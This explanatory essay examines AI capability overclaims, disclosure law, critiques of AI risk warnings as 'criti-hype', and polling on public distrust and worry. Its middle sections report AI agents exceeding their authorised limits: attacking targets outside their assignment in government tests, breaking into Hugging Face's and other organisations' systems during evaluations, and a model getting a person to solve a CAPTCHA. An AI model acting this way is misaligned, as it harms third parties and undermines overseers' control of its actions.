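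The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) protects investors. In January 2025 it settled a case against Presto Automation, which sold restaurants a system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had said that its AI eliminated the need for human order-takers, but the SEC found that people had to step in on the vast majority of orders. Presto agreed not to break the law again and paid no penalty, partly because of its poor finances.

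Private and public companies alike must not deceive their investors, but a stock listing gives more people a reason and a right to sue. A company that goes public, as Anthropic was preparing to do in November 2026, must file a prospectus. If the prospectus contains an important false statement, investors can generally sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. After going public, the company must also publish regular reports, which its top executives certify.

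However, a stock market listing does not oblige a company to publish the number of attempts behind a score. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue over pure silence under the main anti-fraud rule, though they can sue over a half-truth. Listed companies also have some legal protection for forecasts that carry proper warnings, but not in an initial public offering. The law is therefore weakest on omissions and predictions, which are among the things readers find hardest to check.

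### Laws on frontier models

The newer laws apply to "frontier" or "general-purpose" models, roughly the most powerful and widely useful ones. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers to document how they trained and tested a general-purpose model, and to give these documents to the EU's AI Office on request. It has also required developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice promise to send the AI Office a safety report on each of these models, but the public may see only a summary or nothing.

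California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also say how involved outside evaluators were. The law bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the ban doesn't cover claims about how well a model does mathematics or office work. Penalties are up to $1 million per violation.

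New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally gives them 15 days. Illinois' SB 315 adds audits from 2028. Auditors could discover an inflated score, but only if their job included checking capability claims as well as safety procedures.

### Which overclaims the law might have caught

Most of the overclaims were made before these frontier laws applied. The table gives a rough assessment of how each would have fared if all the laws had been in force, not the outcomes of actual cases.

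| Episode | Laws against false claims | Frontier-model laws |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini video | Plausible FTC case, because viewers thought they were seeing a real conversation | No |
| Devin | Plausible FTC case, because the system had not done the advertised job | No |
| Llama 4 rating | Possible, though Meta had labelled the version it tested | EU officials could have asked for the test records |
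| o3 on FrontierMath | Weak, because the score may be accurate | EU officials could have asked for the test records |
| GPT-4's bar exam percentile | Weak, because the figure had a source | EU officials could have asked for the test records |
| Optimus | Difficult, because Tesla made no explicit claim | No |
| Ten Erdős problems | Unlikely, because the post came down quickly and advertised no product | No |
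| A-Lab | Unlikely, because it was academic research | No |

The Gemini video has a close precedent. In 1965 the Supreme Court upheld an FTC order against Colgate-Palmolive over a television advertisement in which a razor appeared to shave sandpaper covered in the company's shaving cream. The "sandpaper" was sand on a sheet of plexiglass. The Court held that it was deceptive to make viewers think they had seen a real test, whether or not the cream could do what the advertisement showed. Google could have defended itself by pointing to the blog post that described the still images and prompts.

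Even the plausible cases would have been slow, because regulators usually need months or years. The journalist who questioned the Gemini video needed one day. These laws are therefore more useful for deterring misleading claims than for helping readers judge an announcement.

### Objections to more disclosure

Companies say that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. Wan and colleagues accept that companies have reasons to keep quiet about computing resources, which may give them an edge over rivals, and about training data, which can attract copyright lawsuits. IBM's score of 95 shows that near-complete disclosure is possible, but IBM sells mainly to businesses that want disclosure, and it may have less to lose than a leading AI developer. The objection is much weaker for the number of attempts behind a score, because a rival could learn very little from it. SB 53 offers a reasonable compromise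 for other details. A company may remove trade secrets from what it publishes, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and keep the full version for five years.

Security is a better reason to withhold some facts, since a detailed account of a weapons test might help someone build a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues would let a company show such details only to an independent body, which would then confirm in the published report that it had seen them. The security concern does not justify secrecy about an ordinary coding test.

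Disclosure also takes staff time. One company told the index's researchers that its team was too busy to prepare a report, and developers often write model cards under tight deadlines. McCaslin and colleagues therefore supply a three-page template. Companies already need many of the missing settings to run a test, so publishing them should take little extra work. Outside audits are more expensive, which is a good reason to limit them to large companies.

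The most troublesome objection is that companies will learn to fill in forms without becoming more honest. STREAM grades how well a company describes a test, so a clear report of a bad test could score well. Earlier editions of the transparency index gave credit for descriptions as empty as saying a language model was capable of "text generation". Wan and colleagues have tightened that question, but scores still rose an average of almost ten points after companies saw their initial scores and responded. Some of that increase was real disclosure, though companies may also have become better at filling in the form.

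A short disclosure form would be harder to game than a long one if it covered only facts that would have exposed past overclaims, such as the model version, the number of attempts and any human help. It would also make existing laws more useful, because a false number on a form is much easier to prosecute than an omission or a boast.

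## Are warnings about dangerous AI a form of advertising?

Companies that announce their AI systems' capabilities also warn that the systems could be dangerous. Many critics see these warnings as boasts, because calling a product dangerous implies that it is powerful. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, jokes that a technology able to wipe out civilisation can surely handle a customer's work emails.

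### Criti-hype

Critics usually call this "criti-hype". Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the term in a 2021 essay, defining it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype" (quoted in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch*, 2026). The term can apply even when no company has issued a warning. In *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, Sharma (2024) cites a US senator who worried that emotion-recognition software would help governments pick out dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy. Sharma thinks the software can't read emotions at all, because people don't show them uniformly. A law based on the senator's fear might ban the software at protests but leave employers free to use it, and would support the makers' claim that it works.

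Later critics applied the word "criti-hype" to warnings from people inside the companies. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who still works there, put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Richard Seymour, writing in Jacobin, calls such warnings criti-hype but doesn't doubt that both men believe them. Serazio accepts that the risks may be real but says the warnings help sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, is harsher, calling the warnings "self-promotion masquerading as self-criticism" and complaining that Coxon and Hubinger offered no evidence.

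Calling a warning "advertising" can mean that it helps the company, that the company issued it for that reason, or that it is false. A burglar-alarm salesman who warns of a wave of burglaries profits from the warning, and that may be his only reason for giving it, but the wave may still be real. Once someone has tested a company's claim, the company's motive and past record matter much less.

A warning can also exaggerate a model's abilities, just as a product announcement can. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 included a frightening story in which the model got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out machines. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) points out that the card left out the prompts and interventions by the humans running the test. Tesla made a similar omission when it let guests assume that its robots were acting alone.

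### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several coherent paragraphs, but released only a much smaller version. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", fearing that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others and mass-produce spam. KDnuggets' *Examining the Transformer Architecture* (2019) reported the complaint that withholding the full model broke OpenAI's founding promise to make AI open to all.

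OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. According to MIT Technology Review, the first was 8% of the size of the full model and the second, in May, about a quarter. That summer, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, the company said in a report that it knew of no malicious use of the versions it had released and that five other groups had already replicated the full model. OpenAI released the full model in November.

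The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* concludes that GPT-2 led to nothing except more curiosity about OpenAI. That is probably close to true, though misuse would have been hard to spot because OpenAI's research partners had found GPT-2's writing very difficult to detect. OpenAI's claim about the model's capability was sound, but the danger appears to have been much smaller than it feared.

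This doesn't show that the fear was insincere. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision at the time, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce. OpenAI had no commercial product to promote in February 2019, but it needed money, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. The publicity may well have helped OpenAI, whatever its reasons for withholding the model.

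### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced it would give its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations because the model was too good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports the company's claim that the model had found "thousands" of serious vulnerabilities in a month. One had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Developers had fixed that flaw, but 99% of the others remained unfixed, and Anthropic had not yet reported how many it had confirmed.

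Sam Altman of OpenAI called the restrictions "fear-based marketing". Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* notes that OpenAI released a security tool not long afterwards and restricted access to it. Gary Marcus argued in more detail, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, that freely downloadable models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its recent predecessors. He still thought the demonstration proved that governments needed to prepare.

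The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests and reported the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The main test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploration to full control. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

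The simulated network was an easy target. Nobody was defending it, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and it started with access to the network. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended systems, but the institute could not say whether it would succeed against good defences. The model also failed a second simulation, of an industrial system, although it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part.

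Ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate well. With three successes, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 60%. In later AI Security Institute tests, a newer version of Mythos completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial simulation in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first attack in 3 of 10, the same as the original Mythos. Anthropic was therefore right that the danger was growing, and Marcus was right that Mythos did not stay far ahead of other models for long.

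The institute did not check the "thousands" of vulnerabilities, and judging Anthropic's motives was outside its remit, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* explains. Marcus returned to those motives two months later in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, when Anthropic put Mythos on general sale with added safeguards, and observed that the company's valuation had jumped in the meantime. The release doesn't settle much about the motives, because a company that wanted time to build safeguards and let others fix their software would have done the same thing as one that wanted two months of headlines.

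### GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its risk framework and one none of its earlier models had reached. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking abilities. Two days later, in the launch post *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promoted the model as state of the art in several fields, including cybersecurity, so the advertisement rested on the same capability claim as the warning.

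OpenAI wrote the framework and awarded the rating, so the rating alone is weak evidence. The AI Security Institute tested a version of Astra with OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reported that in 29.2% of runs the model attacked targets outside its assignment by tampering with software they relied on. The figure for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%. These results come from simulations, and they support the claim that Astra is more dangerous than its predecessor, but they don't establish that "Critical" is the right label.

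A warning that a model can break into anything makes it sound powerful. Warnings about disobedience are harder to explain as advertising, because a model that attacks the wrong target sounds like a liability to a business that wants to give it office work.

The break-ins of 2026 were even more embarrassing. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face while pursuing a goal in a test, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real organisations' systems during faulty evaluations. The first public account of the attack on Hugging Face came from Hugging Face itself, before OpenAI had worked out that its agents were probably responsible.

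These incidents make it hard to argue that the companies invented the hacking abilities, but they are much weaker evidence of extinction risk. Seymour argues that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat, and that talk of AI turning on humanity mistakes a figure of speech for a real cause. A program can do damage without having goals in his sense, but a break-in by software is still far from human extinction. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* takes the fears seriously but describes percentages such as Hubinger's as guesswork.

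### What a company gives up

Anyone can issue a warning, so a company's warning is more convincing when the company also accepts a cost. Suppose a warning brings a company publicity worth *G*, and holding back the product costs it *C* in lost sales. A company that doesn't believe its own warning will hold back only if *G* is greater than *C*. A company that believes its warning will also count the harm it expects to avoid, *H*, and will hold back if *G* + *H* is greater than *C*.

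If the publicity is worth $200 million, a delay that costs $50 million doesn't distinguish the two companies, because both would accept it. A delay that costs $1 billion makes sense only for a company that expects to avoid more than $800 million of harm. The company itself might suffer some of that harm, through lawsuits or lost customers. An expensive delay is therefore good evidence that a company believes in the danger, but not that it is acting for the public's benefit.

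In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

Sceptics can reasonably reply that two weeks is a short pause, and that OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra to sell when it shelved the successor. A model that exceeds its instructions may also be a bad product, in which case shelving it was ordinary quality control. OpenAI didn't seem to expect the news to deter investors, either. The day after the report, Reuters cited a Bloomberg story that the company was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Outsiders can't calculate *C*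 or *G* for any of these decisions. Still, the shelved release is probably the best evidence of sincerity, because OpenAI gave up a product launch over a fault that no advertiser would choose to publicise.

The warnings may hurt a company even when it holds nothing back. Big Technology argues that they were prompting politicians to call for hearings and pauses just when the companies needed rapid growth before going public, which would make them "a massive failure" as marketing. This is a fair objection to the idea of a clever plot, but the warnings could still be advertising, because companies sometimes run bad campaigns. The harm may also be spread more widely than the benefit, since a new regulation slows the whole industry while headlines about a frighteningly capable model promote the company that built it.

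Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, calls companies' warnings about dangerous AI "doom trolling" and says that companies could build and promote useful products without them. Companies do have that choice, but most people would want a company that thought its product might be dangerous to say so.

### Favourable regulation

Critics also accuse companies of issuing warnings to shape the law. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) collects arguments that talk of extinction gives executives influence over the rules, lets them appear to welcome regulation while less dramatic systems escape it, and draws attention away from copyright and surveillance. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares the industry with American cigarette companies, which responded to evidence of harm in the 1950s by asking for more research. He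 argues that AI companies do something new by flooding the debate with possible future risks.

The simplest form of this theory is that governments will decide AI is too dangerous for anyone except a few large, well-connected companies. The laws passed so far fit it badly. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly bind the largest developers, including the companies giving the warnings, rather than their small rivals. A licensing system that small companies could not afford would fit the theory much better.

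The distraction argument is harder to dismiss, because a company's leaders can sincerely fear extinction and still be glad that nobody is asking about copyright. One way to test it is to compare the laws a company supports on distant dangers with the laws it lobbies against on present ones.

### People with nothing to sell

People outside AI companies also warn about dangerous AI, which weakens the case that the warnings are advertising. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human control. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, both campaign on the issue. Alexander counts both as unaffiliated with AI companies, though Hinton worked at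 Google until he left in 2023 to speak out.

Others risked losing money. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024, even though this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Big Technology argues that whistleblowers can profit from podcasts, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, but accepts that this doesn't make them wrong. Refusing to sign would also have been a risky way to make money, because the shares were already valuable and the book deals were uncertain.

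Some AI executives also expressed their fears before their products existed, so they can't have invented the fears to sell those products, though they may have since found them useful. Alexander links to a 2013 debate in which Dario Amodei discussed the dangers of superintelligence, years before he co-founded Anthropic and before he worked in technology at all. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) notes that Elon Musk gave $10 million to research on keeping AI beneficial two years before critics began to accuse him of using the issue commercially.

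Agreement among so many people is good evidence that their fear is sincere, but it is weaker evidence that the fear is correct if they got the idea from the same place. Seymour traces much of the agreement to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to the effective altruism movement, which has discussed the risk for years.

Financial interest can also favour reassurance. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, says he isn't worried, but Alexander points out that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company. A reader who discounts Amodei's alarm because he sells AI should discount LeCun's calm for the same reason.

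## Does distrust of AI hype make the public discount risk warnings?

The public hears warnings about AI from the same companies that advertise it, so people tired of overclaims might also stop listening to the warnings. Polls give little sign that this has happened on a large scale. In autumn 2026, most Americans distrusted the leaders of AI companies, and most also worried that AI could threaten human survival. But the polls don't show how worried Americans would have been if they had trusted the companies more.

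### Two effects of distrust

Distrust of AI hype can make a risk warning either less or more worrying. A warning about dangerous AI assumes that AI systems can do serious harm, or soon will be able to, and someone who thinks companies exaggerate their systems' abilities has a reason to doubt that. But the same person may also conclude that the companies are careless or dishonest, and a careless company is more likely to lose control of what it has built.

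A walk-back can make a reader less impressed by an AI system but more afraid of it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a new system could break into banks and, if it could, a 20% chance that its maker would let that happen. The combined chance of a break-in is 10%. After the company walks back a claim, the reader lowers the chance that the system is capable to 40%, but now thinks the company so careless that the chance it would allow a break-in rises to 30%. The combined chance is now 12%. If the reader had raised the chance of the company allowing a break-in only to 22%, the combined chance would have fallen to about 9%.

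The grid shows the attitudes one might expect from different combinations of belief and trust.

| | Trusts AI companies | Distrusts AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Believes AI is very capable, or soon will be | Takes warnings seriously but may be content with voluntary safeguards | Worries most and wants binding rules |
| Thinks companies exaggerate AI's abilities | Worries little and sees AI as an ordinary product | Dismisses warnings as advertising, but may want rules on jobs, privacy or faulty products |

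Trusting a company to tell the truth is also different from trusting it to act responsibly. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone and that none of the companies is acting responsibly. Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją. Zostały nam cztery lata?* reported that he also denied that his post was a marketing ploy, but some commentators were not convinced.

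### What the polls show

Americans had little confidence in AI companies even before the incidents of summer 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults. About six in ten had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% the year before.

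People can distrust AI companies without thinking that AI is overhyped. Eileen Yam of Pew told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that 36% of Americans thought the media described AI about right, 36% thought the coverage understated it, and only 21% thought the coverage exaggerated it. People might have answered differently about companies' own announcements, but these figures suggest that fewer Americans think AI is overhyped than distrust the companies.

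Pollsters seldom publish how the same people answered questions about both distrust and worry, which is what would show whether the two go together. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, breaks its answers down by party, age and use of AI. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, comes closer. It breaks down views of risk by how much people know about AI's capabilities, but someone can know a lot about AI and still distrust the companies' claims.

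The published totals still show the smallest possible overlap. If the percentages of people giving two answers add up to more than 100, at least the excess must have given both. El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* describes a Quinnipiac University poll from autumn 2026 in which 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 73% were worried that future AI systems could threaten human survival. At least 47% must therefore have held both views.

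The same calculation works for three other polls. In Pew's survey, 59% lacked confidence in companies, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, conducted on 13–15 September 2026, days after Coxon's resignation. Android Central describes an October 2025 Yahoo poll of 1,770 adults.

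| Poll | Distrust or disbelief | Worry or support for rules | Smallest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, autumn 2026 | 74% have little or no trust in AI companies' leaders | 73% worry that AI could threaten human survival | 47% |
| Quinnipiac, autumn 2026 | 74%, as above | 86% would make companies meet independent safety standards | 60% |
| Pew, February 2026 | 59% lack confidence in companies | 63% think AI is advancing too quickly | 22% |
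| Yahoo, October 2025 | 61% think AI will probably never surpass human intelligence | 53% think AI will probably destroy humanity | 14% |
| Politico, September 2026 | 26% think the warnings are marketing | 63% see at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 0% |

In the Quinnipiac poll, at least 47 of every 74 people who distrusted the companies' leaders, or almost two-thirds, were worried about human survival. Distrust clearly did not lead most of them to ignore the danger, but it could still have made them less worried than they would have been otherwise. The poll's totals are even consistent with everyone who trusted the leaders being worried, in which case distrust would be associated with less worry.

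The Politico poll has the most direct question about hype. About half of respondents said that AI leaders who warn of extinction genuinely believe it, while 26% said the warnings were marketing to make AI products seem more powerful or important. According to Interia, 22% of respondents saw very little or no risk of AI destroying humanity. These may be largely the same people, which would mean that those who call the warnings marketing also tend to dismiss the danger, but the published totals aren't enough to tell. The 26% is far below the 74% who distrusted the companies' leaders in the Quinnipiac poll, so many Americans seem to distrust those leaders but still think they are sincere about extinction.

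The Yahoo result is odder, because at least 14% of respondents thought both that AI would probably never be smarter than humans and that it would probably destroy them. They may have been thinking of people misusing AI, which wouldn't require it to surpass human intelligence. They may also have answered carelessly, as people often do in polls about the distant future.

Comparisons between political groups mostly fit the idea that distrust increases worry. Gallup found that Republicans trusted businesses with AI more than other groups did, though their trust fell from 41% to 35% in a year. In an October 2026 poll described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction, compared with 40% of Democrats. However, President Trump had called the warnings a "hoax", so Republicans may have been following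 him rather than acting on their trust in business. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern barely changed among conservatives between 2023 and 2026 (45% to 44%) but rose among liberals from 42% to 61%. If AI hype had led the public to ignore warnings, concern among liberals should not have risen so much.

Distrust also seems to increase support for regulation. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a poll of 2,051 adults from 16–18 September 2026. People tended to doubt that companies would manage AI responsibly on their own, and CBS News concluded that this led to wider calls for government restrictions. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 73% worried that companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that most respondents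 also wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards.

The public may also discount the warnings by believing them and doing nothing. Jain, in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In the survey, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters surveyed thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI that highly. Distrust of hype might explain some of this, but so might concern about food prices or a feeling that voters can't do anything about AI.

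Pew's February survey came before the warnings and incidents of July to September, but one question suggests that these changed public opinion surprisingly little. In that survey, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% said AI was developing "too fast" in a poll published that October. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Pew recorded 16% as unsure and the later poll recorded almost nobody as unsure.

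### Experiments with warnings

Polls can't show what causes what, so experiments are more useful here. The best-known one tests whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. A 2023 *Nature* editorial made this complaint, urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

In three survey experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi randomly assigned 10,800 participants to read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

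The result is good evidence that warnings can still raise concern among people who have been hearing about AI hype for years. It doesn't show whether warnings distract governments and research funders, which have limited time and money. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) doubts another part of the complaint, that talk of extinction creates hype and investment. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asks why people can't care about both present and future dangers, and the participants in the experiments seem to have done so.

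Hoes and Gilardi varied the message but not the speaker, so their experiments don't show whether the same headline has less effect when it comes from a company with a record of overclaims. Older research on persuasion suggests that the speaker's interests matter. In 1966 the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had students read a convicted criminal's opinions about the courts. He was persuasive when he argued for giving the courts more power, which was against his own interest, but not when he argued for giving them less. A company that holds back a product might gain credibility in the same way, but a 1966 study of school students is weak evidence of how voters will respond to a technology company.

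### What false alarms do

Disaster research also helps us guess how the public will react, because weather services and civil defence agencies have worried for decades that false alarms make people discount later warnings. In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described laboratory experiments in which he threatened people with an electric shock, cancelled it, and later threatened them again. They showed less fear the second time.

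Tornadoes provide the most striking evidence from outside the laboratory. About 75% of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, but the share varies by place. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter used this variation to study tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004. When the local share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a tornado was expected to kill between 12% and 29% more people and injure between 14% and 32% more. Simmons argued in The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* that reducing false alarms was worthwhile even though forecasters would then miss more storms.

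Surveys of how people respond to the warnings are less consistent. Joseph Ripberger and colleagues (2015) found that people who thought their local warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and that those with less trust were less likely to say they would take shelter. Another survey found that the actual rate of false alarms predicted how people behaved but did not predict what they believed the rate to be. Four later surveys, with 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States, found little reason to fear that false alarms make people complacent. The actual rate did not predict whether residents took protective action.

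One reason for the conflicting results may be that people don't notice small differences in how often false alarms occur. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) had participants decide whether to pay to salt a town's roads on a series of simulated winter nights. Participants followed advice less often when it produced many false alarms, but slightly reducing the false alarms made no significant difference. Telling people the probability of freezing did more to improve both their willingness to follow the advice and the quality of their decisions.

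AI companies could also give probabilities in their warnings, but they have no record comparable to that of weather forecasters, who can check whether it freezes on 30% of the nights when they predict a 30% chance. Nobody can check a 10% chance of human extinction this way. Probabilities would be more useful in narrower warnings, such as those about how often a model attacks the wrong target in a test.

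### Is an overclaim a false alarm?

A false tornado warning and a false AI announcement both make the source look less reliable. But people also learn from the tornado warning that a danger was exaggerated, whereas most AI overclaims exaggerate an ability. Kevin Weil's claim that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, for example, was not a warning. A reader who learns that it was wrong has learned almost nothing about whether OpenAI's agents might break into another company's computers.

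OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 in 2019 is a much closer match, because the company warned of misuse that apparently turned out to be minor. The match is still imperfect, because people can see within an hour or so whether a tornado has arrived, while a warning about what AI may do by 2030 can't be proven false until then. The public may well get bored before that and treat the warning as false because nothing has happened yet.

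AI companies also differ from weather services because they build the thing they warn about. Too many false tornado alarms may make people trust forecasts less, but they won't make people expect more storms. An AI company that exaggerates, however, may seem more dangerous. The cry-wolf research is therefore a fair guide to how much people will believe a company's warnings, but it doesn't account for distrust making the company seem more dangerous, which may explain why worry about AI has stayed so high.

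### How politicians received the warnings of 2026

The clearest sign that people can distrust AI companies and still fear AI comes from Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee. In the week of Coxon's resignation, he said on television, "This is scary stuff." Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reported that he and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar hoped to advance a bill on catastrophic risks that would require developers to test their models with government experts. Mediafax's *Majoritatea americanilor ce suspendarea dezvoltării IA* reported that Cruz also recalled being alarmed when Elon Musk told him AI had a 10–20% chance of destroying humanity.

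Two weeks later, in Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), Cruz accused the companies of "rent-seeking", meaning seeking rules that would protect them from competitors. These positions are compatible, but Cruz's support for a particular law may depend on which one he has in mind.

Other Republicans were more dismissive. Senator Rick Scott of Florida told Raw Story that businesses that asked him for regulation when he was governor really wanted less competition. Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether AI companies were creating demand for their own security products. He opposed slowing down because China would not, but wanted the companies to put their engineering effort into safety. Prior (2026), in *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings As Regulation Debate Erupts*, described growing suspicion of the companies' motives among Republican lawmakers.

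Many Democrats drew the opposite conclusion from the same warnings. Formosa Deportiva's *Washington scrambles to meet calls for AI guardrails* quotes Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona comparing the companies to Dr. Frankenstein telling everyone that the monster was escaping. Bernie Sanders, an independent, proposed a ban on superintelligent AI, citing the companies' admission that they don't fully understand the technology. Both men treated distrust of the companies as a reason to act on the warnings.

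The attack on Hugging Face gave lawmakers evidence beyond the companies' own claims. Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* reported that Josh Hawley, a Republican, had opened an investigation of the attack, while Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. Senators can investigate an attack that has already happened even if they dismiss every extinction warning as marketing.

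At a New York City Council hearing on 5 October, the speaker, Julie Menin, asked representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta about the risk of a catastrophe. None could quantify it, and she called their answers "troubling at best", according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). Menin said three of the four companies had agreed to appear only after the council threatened to subpoena them. The hearing was bad publicity for the companies, which critics accuse of using fear to advertise, and their vague answers seem to have made Menin more concerned.

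Congress had done little by late 2026, but that is weak evidence that it disbelieved the warnings. Lawmakers disagreed about what to regulate and had few working days left before the November elections. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed an emergency session because he thought hasty rules would let China win the AI race, a view compatible with fully accepting that AI is dangerous. Gold and Wu (2026) noted in September, in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, that OpenAI was the company most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate, so the warnings had not produced agreement even with industry support. Mills (2026) reported in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* that leading Democrats demanded new restrictions in late November, after Axios reported on safety alarms inside the companies.

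### An experiment that would separate the effects

None of these polls, experiments or political episodes isolates the effect of distrust of AI hype on how people respond to a warning. A researcher could test for that effect by randomly assigning participants to read one of three true news stories. The first would describe a walk-back, such as the one over the Erdős problems. The second would describe a claim that outsiders confirmed, such as the unit distance disproof. The third would be unrelated to AI.

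Everyone would then read the same warning about AI and hacking, randomly attributed to the company in the news story, a rival company, or a scientist with no financial interest in AI. The researcher would ask participants how likely it is that AI has the dangerous ability, whether the speaker is honest, whether AI companies are careful, and how likely serious harm is. Survey answers cost participants nothing, so the researcher could also ask them to divide a small payment between themselves and an AI safety charity.

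If the walk-back lowered both belief in the dangerous ability and concern about it, hype would be making people discount warnings. If it lowered trust in the companies' care and raised support for regulation, the second effect would be occurring. Both effects might occur and cancel out, so a study that asked only about overall concern could find no change. Comparing responses to the three speakers would show whether people lose trust only in the company that made the mistake or also in its rivals and independent scientists.

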